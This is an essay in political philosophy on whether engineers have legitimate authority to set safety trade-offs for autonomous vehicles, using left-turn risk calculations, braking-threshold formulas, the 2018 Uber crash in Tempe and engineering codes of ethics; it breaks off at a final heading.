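# The legitimacy of engineers' authority over design decisions that shape society

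## What do engineers decide for other people, and what would make that legitimate?

Engineers regularly make decisions for people who had no say in them. An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that performs the whole driving task itself in at least some places and conditions. The team that writes its driving software decides how large a gap in traffic it needs before it crosses, how much room it leaves a cyclist, and whether it cuts through a school zone to save time. Each of these is a design choice, meaning a decision fixed in a product or system that determines how it affects people. Political philosophers have long asked what entitles a government to decide for its citizens, and some philosophers of technology now ask the same about the people who design machines.

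Johannes Himmelreich's *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) starts with the unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic in countries that drive on the right. It is among the most dangerous ordinary manoeuvres, though the risk of any one turn is negligible. A car can avoid it by driving around the block, which is safer but slower. Someone who designs the behaviour of a whole fleet has to decide whether its cars will make such turns.

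### The price of a left turn

The designer is trading travel time against injuries, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a fleet makes a million unprotected left turns a day, and one turn in 10 million injures somebody. That comes to 365 million turns and 36.5 injuries a year. Suppose also that driving around the block instead adds two minutes and, for simplicity, no risk of its own. Avoiding every turn would then add 730 million minutes, or about 12.2 million hours, of travel a year. That is about 333,000 hours, or 38 years of continuous travel, for each injury avoided. The ratio would be the same for a fleet a tenth of the size.

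Engineers can measure nearly everything in this calculation, and they already collect the kind of data it needs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, reports its collisions to California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, including any contact, however minor. With enough records of left turns, a company could replace the invented rate of one in 10 million with a measured one. But no amount of data would show whether preventing one injury is worth 333,000 hours.

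Better engineering changes the options, but someone still has to choose among them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the injuries come from the tenth of turns made at the worst junctions. Avoiding only those turns would prevent about 18 injuries a year and take 1.2 million extra hours, or roughly 67,000 hours per injury, which is a much better trade than avoiding every turn. Avoiding the remaining turns as well would take 600,000 hours for each injury prevented, and someone would still have to decide whether to do that.

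Engineering method also supplies no neutral way to find the best balance. Engineers routinely accept poor performance on one criterion in return for good performance on another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* explains, Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that this task has the same structure as combining many people's votes, with the design criteria in place of the voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1950 that no voting method can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. A similar result holds for most design problems with several criteria, so engineers cannot rigorously define which design is "optimal". They can avoid the difficulty by deciding how many hours of travel time are equivalent to one injury, but people disagree about that number.

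Moral philosophers have proposed several tests for when one person may impose a risk on another, and they give different answers about the left turn. The traditional test in risk analysis is whether total benefits exceed total risks, so it permits the turn if the hours saved outweigh the injuries. Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that the risk must belong to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Under his test, it matters whether a pedestrian who never rides in the cars gains anything from them. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person on the street a veto, and Hansson warned that it could produce a "society of stalemates". More recently, Maheshwari and Nyholm proposed testing whether the arrangement lets whoever imposes the risk exercise arbitrary power over other people's safe options. A company with a very safe car could still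 fail that test if it were free to raise the risk whenever it chose.

### One choice, repeated everywhere

Human drivers make the same trade every day, and nobody asks what entitles them to, but each driver decides for only one car. One waits for a long gap and another takes a short one, so the pattern of traffic results from millions of separate judgements. In a fleet, one group of people sets the rule that every car follows at every junction. The risk that a single driver could reasonably ignore becomes an expected number of injuries across the fleet, which the company can estimate before it releases the software. But central control also lets the company correct a bad rule in all its cars at once.

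With one decision, Waymo can change how its whole fleet drives, a power no ordinary driver has. In 2026 the company halted freeway driving for more than two months, resuming at the end of July. Hubbard had earlier suggested that the halt might explain a fall in Waymo's California trips in May and June.

Services of this kind are now common enough for such choices to matter, though they are still far smaller than the invented fleet. At the end of October 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, about 51,000 a day. If each of those rides included one avoidable left turn, the turns would cause about two injuries a year in the state at the invented accident rate, while avoiding them would add about 620,000 hours of detours a year.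 Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), an article on Baidu's third-quarter results. That count appears to include cities where Apollo Go only tests its cars, but it carries passengers with no one at the wheel in Shenzhen and Dubai.

The people who benefit from a fleet's driving are often not the ones who bear its risks. A passenger saves two minutes, but the person hurt may be in an oncoming car or on a crossing. According to Hubbard's figures, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. Other road users bore any risk from those miles, which served the company and its next customers.

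Clients rarely specify a design in enough detail to settle its trade-offs, and engineers define many of their own tasks, for instance by noticing something to improve in an existing product. Engineers might reply that they only find the means to ends set by a client or society, but that is true of only some projects. *How Driverless Cars Think*, a 2018 letter to the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* by two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simple case. Developers can build an AV that always drives as safely as possible or one that always obeys the law, but the two can conflict when the surrounding traffic is speeding. According to the letter, either priority is defensible, and so is a balance between them. The developer has to choose, because the technology does not settle the matter.

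"The developer" is usually a company, and its individual engineers may have little say. Managers and market pressure limit what they can do, and many people share responsibility for a result that none of them fully controlled. The question of engineers' authority is therefore partly about the firms that employ them.

### Why a moral theory or a survey is not enough

Engineers could derive the exchange rate from a moral theory. A utilitarian, who seeks the greatest total happiness, would probably let the cars turn left if the time saved produced more happiness than the detours. Himmelreich objects that it is an open question whether any one moral theory is correct. He adds that even a correct theory would not license engineers to build its answers into everyone's car, because people should be free to act on their own judgement and make certain mistakes. This second objection is much stronger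 for a passenger who prefers a slow, cautious ride than for one who wants to save two minutes in a way that leaves a pedestrian worse off. Freedom to make mistakes does not normally extend to mistakes that harm other people.

Engineers could also find out what people want by watching how they drive or by asking them. Himmelreich considers such data essential but insufficient. Studies have found that drivers' readiness to yield at a crosswalk can differ with the pedestrian's age, race and gender, and an engineer who copied average behaviour could copy that too. Fair-minded people would also disagree, and a survey can measure their disagreement but not show how to resolve it. A passenger may want the car to protect its occupants first, even while thinking that cars in general should do otherwise, and Himmelreich allows that people may sometimes put their own interests first to some extent.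 How far a majority may force the rest to comply is itself a moral question, and he thinks nobody should settle it by counting opinions.

He concludes that ethicists of technology have asked too often what an individual, or a car, should do. They should also ask what makes a good policy or institution, which is a question for political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further reasons for the same shift. The effects of design choices tend to appear only across a whole society, far from the people who made them, and the choices come from collective bodies such as companies and regulators.

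Himmelreich advises corporations to "democratize decisions that affect basic goods", which he says include liberty, safety and opportunity. He mentions government regulation, stakeholder participation and public deliberation as ways to do this, and he suggests letting passengers set some of a car's driving parameters. He does not rank these options, although they would let very different people decide. Letting passengers choose the settings, for example, gives no say to a pedestrian on a crossing.

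### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to determine what happens to other people, and authority is a right to decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* draws the same distinction for governments. Legitimacy is the property of a decision or decision-maker that makes it permissible to impose the decision on people who disagree with it. *Legitimacy* (Bagg and Knight, 2014) frames the general problem as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. The designers of an autonomous vehicle plainly have power over the people around it, but whether they have authority is disputed.

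Theories of legitimacy developed around states, which issue commands and punish people who disobey. A design choice gives the pedestrian no order to obey or disobey, because the car simply goes or waits. So whether people have a duty to obey, which takes up much of the literature on states, matters less here than whether anyone may impose the choice on them.

A design choice raises three separate questions: whether it is right, whether the person or body that made it was entitled to make it, and whether people accept it. A company might choose the morally best trade-off between hours and injuries without being entitled to choose it, just as a neighbour isn't entitled to rewire a house while its owner is away, even if the work is perfect. A legislature might be fully entitled to choose and still choose badly. The philosopher John Rawls allowed for that possibility by treating justice and legitimacy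 as related but distinct, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*.

People can accept a decision that is wrong, or that the decision-maker had no right to make. Social scientists sometimes call an institution legitimate when people accept it, but the normative sense of the word concerns whether they ought to. A million and a half rides in a month are good evidence that passengers accept Waymo's cars, but weak evidence that pedestrians do, and no evidence that passengers accept an exchange rate they have never seen. Similarly, a falling collision rate helps to show that a company is choosing well, but not that it had the right to choose.

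Who makes a design choice matters because people can't always agree on which choice is right. Rawls used the term reasonable pluralism for lasting disagreement about values among people who all reason well and are willing to cooperate fairly. Two residents of the same street, a night-shift nurse who depends on the cars to get home and a parent whose child crosses at the corner, could accept every figure in the left-turn calculation and still set very different exchange rates. Neither need be ignorant or selfish. Some disagreements are not reasonable in this sense, and a driver who yields less often to Black pedestrians is not expressing a reasonable view about mobility. But where a disagreement is reasonable, engineers who say they chose correctly are only adding another opinion to it, and the people who lose out can fairly ask for some other reason to put up with the result.

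### Who might decide, and who might approve

Authority over a design choice could rest on several grounds. Expertise might entitle engineers to decide because they understand better than anyone else what a design will do. Professional duty might also entitle them, because their profession has undertaken to protect the public. Ownership or use might give the decision to the company that makes the car, or to the person who buys it or rides in it.

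If none of these is enough, engineers' choices may need ratification, meaning approval by a body or procedure other than the engineers themselves, before or after the fact. A panel of independent experts could examine a design and its risks. The public could vote on the trade-off, or a company could combine people's stated preferences by a fixed rule. A small panel of ordinary citizens could hear evidence, discuss it and recommend an answer. Public reason would require a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their wider moral outlook. A legislature or regulator may already have dealt with the matter through ordinary law, by permitting the design or setting the conditions under which the cars may drive.

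## Does knowing more give engineers the right to decide?

The case for letting engineers decide because of their expertise resembles an old objection to democracy, which compares politics to medicine. In a matter of life and death, as Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, puts it, what could be stupider than holding a vote? For design choices, the same thought gives a short argument:

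1. Everyone is better off when whoever makes a decision makes it well.
2. Engineers make better decisions about technical matters than other people do.
3. So engineers should make the decisions about technical matters.

Few people would object to engineers deciding how thick to make a brake disc. But the argument uses premises about who would decide well to support a conclusion about who has the right to decide. It also applies to the left turn only if that decision is a technical one.

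### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how deciding well can give someone the right to decide. He called it the service conception of authority, and revised and defended it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Its central claim, the "normal justification thesis", is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons he already has by following the first person's directives than by relying on his own judgement. The directives then replace his judgement on the matter, because weighing each one against his own opinion would bring back the unreliability that made them useful. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry.

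Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, applies the idea to experts. People have reason to follow the directives of someone more reliable, and to set aside their own competing judgement, because doing so is a permissible means of meeting their moral duties. In Viehoff's example, an airline passenger has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot treat him but can tell another passenger what to do. That passenger ought to follow the doctor's orders because the doctor gave them. The doctor needs no special insight into whether the man's life is worth saving, since the passenger who helps already has a duty to try to save him.

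The owner of an autonomous vehicle is in a similar position to the helper. Drivers have a duty not to run people over. If the software avoids this more reliably than the owner does, the owner has reason to let it drive and not to grab the wheel whenever it does something unexpected. On Raz's account, that gives engineers some authority over the owner.

Raz's account does much less to justify what the car does to a pedestrian, because the car does not help her meet any duty of her own. Her complaint is about what the company may impose on her, and Viehoff explicitly leaves open how expertise bears on that. A defender of Raz could reply that the engineers serve her too, if their cars endanger her less than human drivers would. That would give her a good reason to welcome the cars. But many different settings could make her safer than she is now, and her added safety does not show that the engineers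 may choose among them.

Other critics think the thesis fails even for people who do receive directives. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the thesis offers the wrong kind of reason. For example, a cyclist might get to work more safely by always taking the route her neighbour recommends, but she does not wrong the neighbour by taking another. Good advice gives her a reason to listen, but it is hard to see how it could give the neighbour a right to be obeyed.

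### Estlund's question

David Estlund argues that even real expertise does not by itself give someone authority over others. He calls assuming that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks the comparison with medicine is misleading because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, so even the best surgeon may not operate on an unwilling stranger. Most people have never consented to their government's authority, and pedestrians have not consented to how a fleet of vehicles makes left turns.

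Estlund requires a justification for authority that would be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He does not require everyone's actual consent, because then almost no government would have any authority. Crazy or vicious views do not qualify, so a man who believes that his race should rule others cannot veto a principle of equality. But a view can qualify without being true. Estlund argues that even if the pope had privileged knowledge of God's will, this would not entitle a state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The same test applies to expertise, so if reasonable people could doubt that someone knows best what should be done, that person's knowledge does not justify ruling them, even if the doubters are mistaken.

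Estlund applied this to economists in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that some citizens could reasonably doubt the benefits of an economist's extra education, and that this is enough to defeat the case for giving economists more votes. Caplan replied in the same exchange that "because I know best" seems a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy from the start.

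Caplan's first reply works better against pure majority rule than against Estlund, who gives knowledge a place in his own theory. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a government could replace elections with coin flips, which are equally fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must respect a verdict even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth and this can be accepted from every qualified point of view. So for Estlund, knowledge helps justify a procedure that people can accept, but it does not entitle the most knowledgeable person to bypass it.

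### How a defender of Raz can answer

Viehoff defends Raz and rejects rule by experts without sorting people's views into qualified and unqualified ones. He notes that critics doubt whether Estlund can draw that line in a principled way. An expert's directives help only those who can tell who the expert is. Raz accepted a condition of this kind, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs that an authority is legitimate. Placani explains and criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

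An example with invented figures shows how demanding this is. Suppose a person judges correctly 70% of the time on his own. He can take advice from a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a confident impostor, who is right 40% of the time. If he picks the expert with probability *q* and follows the advice he gets, he is right with probability 0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*). That exceeds 70% only if *q* is above 60%. If he can't tell the two apart, he picks the expert only half the time and would do better on his own.

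Political authority also requires most people to identify the same expert, and Viehoff thinks rule by experts fails to meet this requirement. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and two people with different ideas about medicine can agree that one doctor cures more patients than another. Moral judgement is different, because people can assess someone else's record of moral decisions only by using their own moral views. People whose views differ will therefore pick different experts. If they all followed some outward mark of expertise instead, such as a famous company name, Viehoff expects that people without the expertise would soon acquire the mark, and that followers who never knew why it mattered would not notice.

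A resident can check a fleet's collision record much as a customer checks a pair of shoes. But test figures are a good guide only if the test conditions resemble those the cars will meet later, and the letter in Issues warns that some techniques used in these cars, such as deep neural networks, make it hard to tell whether they do. There is no comparable record for checking how many hours should count as much as one injury. The nurse who relies on the cars to get home would think the best judges were people who value mobility highly, while the parent whose child crosses at the corner would choose different ones.

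Viehoff and Estlund therefore agree that engineers' knowledge does not entitle them to set the exchange rate for everyone. They disagree about people who are reasonable but wrong. Suppose everyone in a city could verify that one company's engineers judge best how much room to leave a cyclist, but some residents have reasonable doubts and refuse to believe it. Viehoff thinks these doubts do not defeat the engineers' authority, because the residents could reliably identify the expert. Estlund thinks reasonable doubts do defeat it. His test suits the pedestrian better because it directly addresses her question of what the company may do to her. But it depends on a contested moral claim about whose objections count, which Viehoff's argument does not need.

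Both views are compatible with giving engineers important jobs. Viehoff distinguishes between having a duty to obey experts because of their expertise and having a good reason to appoint them to an office whose authority rests on other grounds. An engineer at a road-safety regulator might hold such an office, but a carmaker's engineers don't acquire one just by being equally skilled.

### How much evidence is enough?

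Estlund and Viehoff both focus on expertise about what should be done. Engineers could reply that they don't claim this expertise and decide only factual questions, such as whether there is an obstacle in the road, but even that decision involves weighing one kind of harm against another.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He observed that people demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

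Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended his argument to earlier stages of research. She discussed studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about borderline slides of liver tissue. Classifying the doubtful slides as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, but reduces the chance that a real danger goes unregulated.

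An autonomous vehicle has to do more than report a probability, because it must either brake or drive on. Let *p* be the probability that a possible obstacle is real. Let *F* be the cost of a needless stop, which may injure a passenger or cause the car behind to run into the back, and let *M* be the cost of missing a real obstacle. If the car drives on, the expected cost is *pM*. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Braking is better when

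*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a missed obstacle is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real obstacle exceeds 1%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. When a shape has a 0.5% chance of being a person, a car with the second threshold brakes and a car with the first drives on. The two cars' engineers could agree entirely about the sensors, the brakes and the shape. Better sensors would make such doubtful cases rarer, but they would not show how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

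The formula assumes that braking prevents all the harm. If braking would prevent only a fraction *r* of the harm, the threshold rises to *F*/(*F* + *rM*). With *M* at 999 times *F* and half the harm preventable, the threshold is still only about 0.2%. So there is usually good reason to brake hard even when a car can no longer avoid a collision.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

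The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

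The car still did not brake. Uber had designed the system to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking. During that second the software could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator could take over, although no alert told the operator that the second had begun. Uber told the investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The car covered about 60 feet in that second, and by then it could not stop within Uber's braking limits. In such cases the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. It was not allowed to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

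In terms of the formula, the delay gave the software time to improve its estimate of *p*, but it also meant braking later. The delay made more sense if the operator was watching the road, because she could stop the car when the software did not, which lowered the expected harm from a missed obstacle. But Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017, which allowed it to run more test cars. This operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down.

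The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Even without the delay, the software would have calculated that it could not stop in time and would only have slowed gradually. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but it found that Uber's choice not to have the car brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

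Much of this was bad engineering, which more expertise could have corrected. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. In simulations that assumed perfectly working sensors, Volvo's system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The apparent tradeoff between needless stops and missed pedestrians had come partly from poor design and a higher speed.

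Better engineering would not have settled how much danger Uber could acceptably impose on people in Tempe while it improved its unfinished self-driving system. Slower testing or a second operator in each car would have protected them but delayed the company's progress.

### Can someone else set the values?

The most ambitious version of the argument from expertise is technocracy, or government by technical experts on the grounds that they know best. The American economist Thorstein Veblen proposed something close to it in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He argued that businessmen held back production to keep prices high, while engineers knew how to run industry at full capacity. He imagined a "soviet of technicians" taking over from the owners, though he thought it a remote prospect. Veblen could treat the question as technical because he assumed the goal was to produce as much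 as possible of what people needed. The left turn has no such agreed goal, since safety and speed are both worth having.

The French philosopher Adeline Barbin thinks that much milder arrangements also leave experts in charge. Deprez reviews her 2024 book, *La démocratie des techniques*, in *To your machines, citizens!* Under what Barbin calls the deficit model, experts give an ignorant public the neutral facts. Under the consultation model, which has largely replaced it, officials also ask for the public's views. Barbin objects that both models separate facts from values, and that consultation serves mainly to make an innovation acceptable. For example, the European Union requires labels on genetically modified food so that shoppers can choose, but the labels give them no chance to discuss whether such crops are a good idea.

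Barbin holds that technical norms are always social norms. Passengers could open the doors of the first subway cars while the train was still moving, and the bold ones jumped off early. Locking the doors until the train stops is a technical specification that also determines how much risk passengers may take. If experts settle such details as matters of fact, the public is involved too late to change them. Barbin therefore wants citizens to help set a technology's goals and permissible methods from the earliest stages, but not to vote on scientific results.

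Defenders of engineers can accept much of this and propose a division of labour, in which other people set the values and engineers find the means. Viehoff thinks this could work when citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do it. The scientist may then have authority over them. Anne Jeffrey defends a "limited epistocracy", in which expert institutions hold some political power but must give citizens several workable options. For the braking rule, a legislature could decide that a missed obstacle is 999 times as bad as a needless stop. Engineers would then calculate the 0.1% threshold, estimate the probabilities and build the brakes. They would have authority over the means because a body entitled to choose the ends had given them the task.

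This is a good answer for the ratio itself, but it would not have been enough in Tempe. Suppose Arizona had set the ratio at 999 and Uber had followed it exactly. The software still would not have accounted for people crossing mid-block, and it still would have discarded its record of a person's movements whenever it reclassified her. It would have applied the ratio only once it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also limited how quickly braking force could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to the maximum force it allowed. These design choices would all count as means under the division of labour, but they all affected how much danger pedestrians faced. A legislature is unlikely to have a view on how quickly braking force should build up, or to know that someone has to decide this.

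Estimating *p* requires further judgements of the same kind, such as how much test data is enough to trust the estimate and whether roads in Arizona are similar enough to roads elsewhere. The ratio also uses one average for how bad a needless stop is, although one stop may only spill a passenger's coffee and another may injure a motorcyclist behind the car. Whoever chooses that average therefore decides how much the motorcyclist's injury counts.

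The division of labour can still work if engineers report these choices instead of settling them silently. They could estimate how many needless stops and missed pedestrians each setting would produce, and let someone else choose. Only people with technical knowledge could produce those estimates, and a panel of independent experts could check them, though the panel would have no special claim to set the ratio of needless stops to missed pedestrians. But outsiders would depend on the engineers to notice which of their many decisions shift risk from one group to another, and technical knowledge helps with that. Outsiders would also depend on them to disclose those decisions even when the company would rather they did not, and technical knowledge gives engineers no reason to do so.

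## Can professional responsibility ground engineers' authority?

Membership of a profession might give engineers a reason to disclose the choices that put other people at risk. Professional responsibility is the set of duties people have as members of a profession, beyond those of law and ordinary morality. Some writers treat these duties as one half of a bargain with society, which suggests an argument for engineers' authority.

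Few people who drive over a bridge could check its calculations. Society therefore lets people with the right training set standards for one another and use their own judgement. In return, they promise to be competent, to put the public's safety first and to discipline members who fail. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a chapter of an engineering ethics textbook, describes professions roughly this way. A defender of engineers' authority could then argue that engineers may decide about left turns because society has granted them that discretion, not merely because they know more than other people.

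Whitbeck (2004), in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, explains why professions want to set their own standards. She knows that a surgeon should not leave instruments inside a patient, but she would not know how to operate even if she could guide the surgeon's hand. She concludes that outside regulation, though sometimes necessary, is a poor substitute for trustworthy professionals. Her argument is persuasive about workmanship but less so about how to weigh travel time against injuries, because anyone who uses the street can form a sensible opinion on that once they have the figures.

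### What the codes require

Engineers set out their half of the bargain in their codes of ethics. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Members of IEEE, an international society for electrical and electronics engineers, make the same commitment in the same words. The Association for Computing Machinery similarly tells computing professionals to approach hard cases with the understanding that "the public good is the paramount consideration" (ACM, 2018).

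The codes differ more in what they require of an engineer whose employer overrules her. NSPE's code is the most specific. If the decision endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". If a client insists on plans that violate engineering standards, she must also withdraw from the project. IEEE members promise to disclose dangers promptly and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, but their code has no procedure for an engineer whose manager has rejected her warning. ACM requires members to report signs of risk and accepts that they may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act. It also asks them to assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can do harm.

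An overruled engineer can therefore object, report and sometimes withdraw, but none of the codes entitles her to put her own design into production. *Engineers' Roles and Responsibilities in Automated Vehicle Ethics* (Whitmore, Samaras and colleagues, 2022) examines the codes of five engineering societies, including IEEE and ACM, for their implications for work on automated vehicles. It summarises the most widely relevant provisions as five activities: considering, identifying, quantifying, mitigating and communicating risks to public welfare. The list does not include deciding how much risk the public should accept. Engineers mitigating a risk must decide when to stop, but the codes give no numerical threshold for doing so.

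### A promise among engineers

The philosopher Michael Davis doubts that a bargain with society explains professional duties at all. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, point out that society recognises engineering as a profession without caring much which code engineers adopt. Early codes also devoted a lot of space to how engineers should treat each other, which hardly mattered to anyone else. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers made protecting a client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. Members' main duty to the public was to provide accurate information about engineering.

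Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, instead defines a profession as a group of people in one occupation who voluntarily organise to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must serve it in a morally permissible way and go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality would otherwise require.

Davis argues that a profession's standards bind its members because breaking them is cheating. Someone who applies for a job as an engineer invites the employer to expect her to meet engineers' standards, and she gets the job partly because of that expectation. If she then does less, she takes the benefits of a cooperative practice without following its rules. Davis says the profession can answer the excuse that she never signed anything by telling her, "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

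Davis does not think that a profession depends on licences or a legal monopoly, so an engineer without a licence can still have professional duties. The argument may not cover everyone who writes driving software, because some of them call themselves developers or research scientists and have never claimed to be engineers.

The larger difficulty for engineers' authority is that engineers make the promise to each other. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's *Thinking Like an Engineer*, observed that Davis judges engineering largely by codes that engineers drew up for themselves. ACM's president similarly introduced its 2018 code as "a contract among ourselves as professionals", as well as a public statement of the profession's responsibilities. A pedestrian benefits if engineers keep such a contract, but she did not negotiate its terms and has no vote on changes to it. People can take on duties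 by agreement among themselves, but they can't acquire a right over somebody who took no part in it.

### Whose view of the public good?

Samuel Florman, an American civil engineer who wrote several books about his profession, objected to the idea that engineers should act as guardians of the public good. From the 1970s onwards, he argued that conscientious engineers disagree about projects such as nuclear power plants just as other citizens do, and that legislatures, regulators and courts exist to settle these disagreements. He thought that engineers owe society competent and honest work within the resulting rules, and that they can campaign as citizens for different rules but should not replace society's view of the public good with their own.

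Suppose the nurse who relies on the cars and the parent whose child crosses at the corner both retrain as engineers and join the same company. Both could sincerely put the public first and still choose different exchange rates for the left turn. If their professional duty entitled them to act on their own views, the risk to everyone on the street would depend on which of them the company assigned to the turn.

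Florman's division of labour works only if society has made a rule. *Self-Driving Cars* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2017) criticises a related view that the philosopher Richard De George held about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerously placed fuel tank. De George thought that engineers should not generally have to challenge their managers' decisions, and that regulators were mainly responsible for correcting such problems. But the Pinto had met the rear-collision standards of its time. Borenstein and colleagues expected standards to be an even weaker safeguard for self-driving cars, because the technology was developing faster than regulators could write rules. Florman could answer that this gap calls for better law, but until that law exists, someone has to choose the cars' settings without a rule from society to follow.

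Some engineers think their profession has deferred to others for too long. In *A History of Fabrication and Action*, Wang, Care and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that other people set an engineer's goals back to Aristotle, who thought craftsmen unfit for political decisions. They argue that this idea still leaves engineers with too little control over the aims and consequences of their work, and that half a century of reminding engineers of their responsibilities has achieved too little, for instance on climate change. They want engineers to see themselves as capable of public leadership. Their argument is a good reason for engineers to take part in public decisions, but a poor one for letting them decide alone. Engineers who did so would exclude others affected by their decisions, such as pedestrians, just as Aristotle's scheme excluded craftsmen.

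### From a duty to a right

A duty to protect people sometimes brings a power over them. A lifeguard could hardly keep swimmers alive if she had no right to order them out of the water during a lightning storm. But the town that employs her gave her that power for a limited purpose. She may close the beach until the storm passes, but not for the whole summer just because she thinks swimming isn't worth one drowning a year.

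Engineers have occasionally held a similar power. Luegenbiehl and Davis describe the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's boosters, unanimously recommended against launching because they feared the seals between the booster segments would fail in the cold. The Space Center wanted to launch but would not without the company's approval. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, at first stood by his objections. Then his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer, and he changed his mind. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

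Lund's training and professional duty gave him excellent reasons to refuse. But his refusal could have stopped the launch only because the Space Center's procedure required his company's approval. He was also judging a risk that nobody wanted to take, since the Space Center did not want to sacrifice seven lives to launch on time. The left turn is different because people who agree about how dangerous it is still disagree about whether to accept the danger.

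The duty to hold safety "paramount" does not settle that disagreement. Engineers don't take it to mean that safety always comes first. If it meant that, cars would have to avoid every unprotected left turn, even if this added 600,000 hours of travel for each injury prevented, and keeping them off the road would be safer still. The NSPE and IEEE codes also mention the public's "welfare", which includes getting home sooner, so the clause covers both safety and travel time but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Borenstein and colleagues also find it unclear how to apply the clause to particular cases, especially when professionals disagree.

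In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an attempt to turn engineers' professional duty into a wider power. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had a code that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. When the government challenged the ban, NSPE argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a profession could not overrule that decision because it thought competition made the public less safe. The ban had also protected engineers' fees, which shows the further risk that a profession allowed to define the public good may favour its own interests.

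### An experiment on the public

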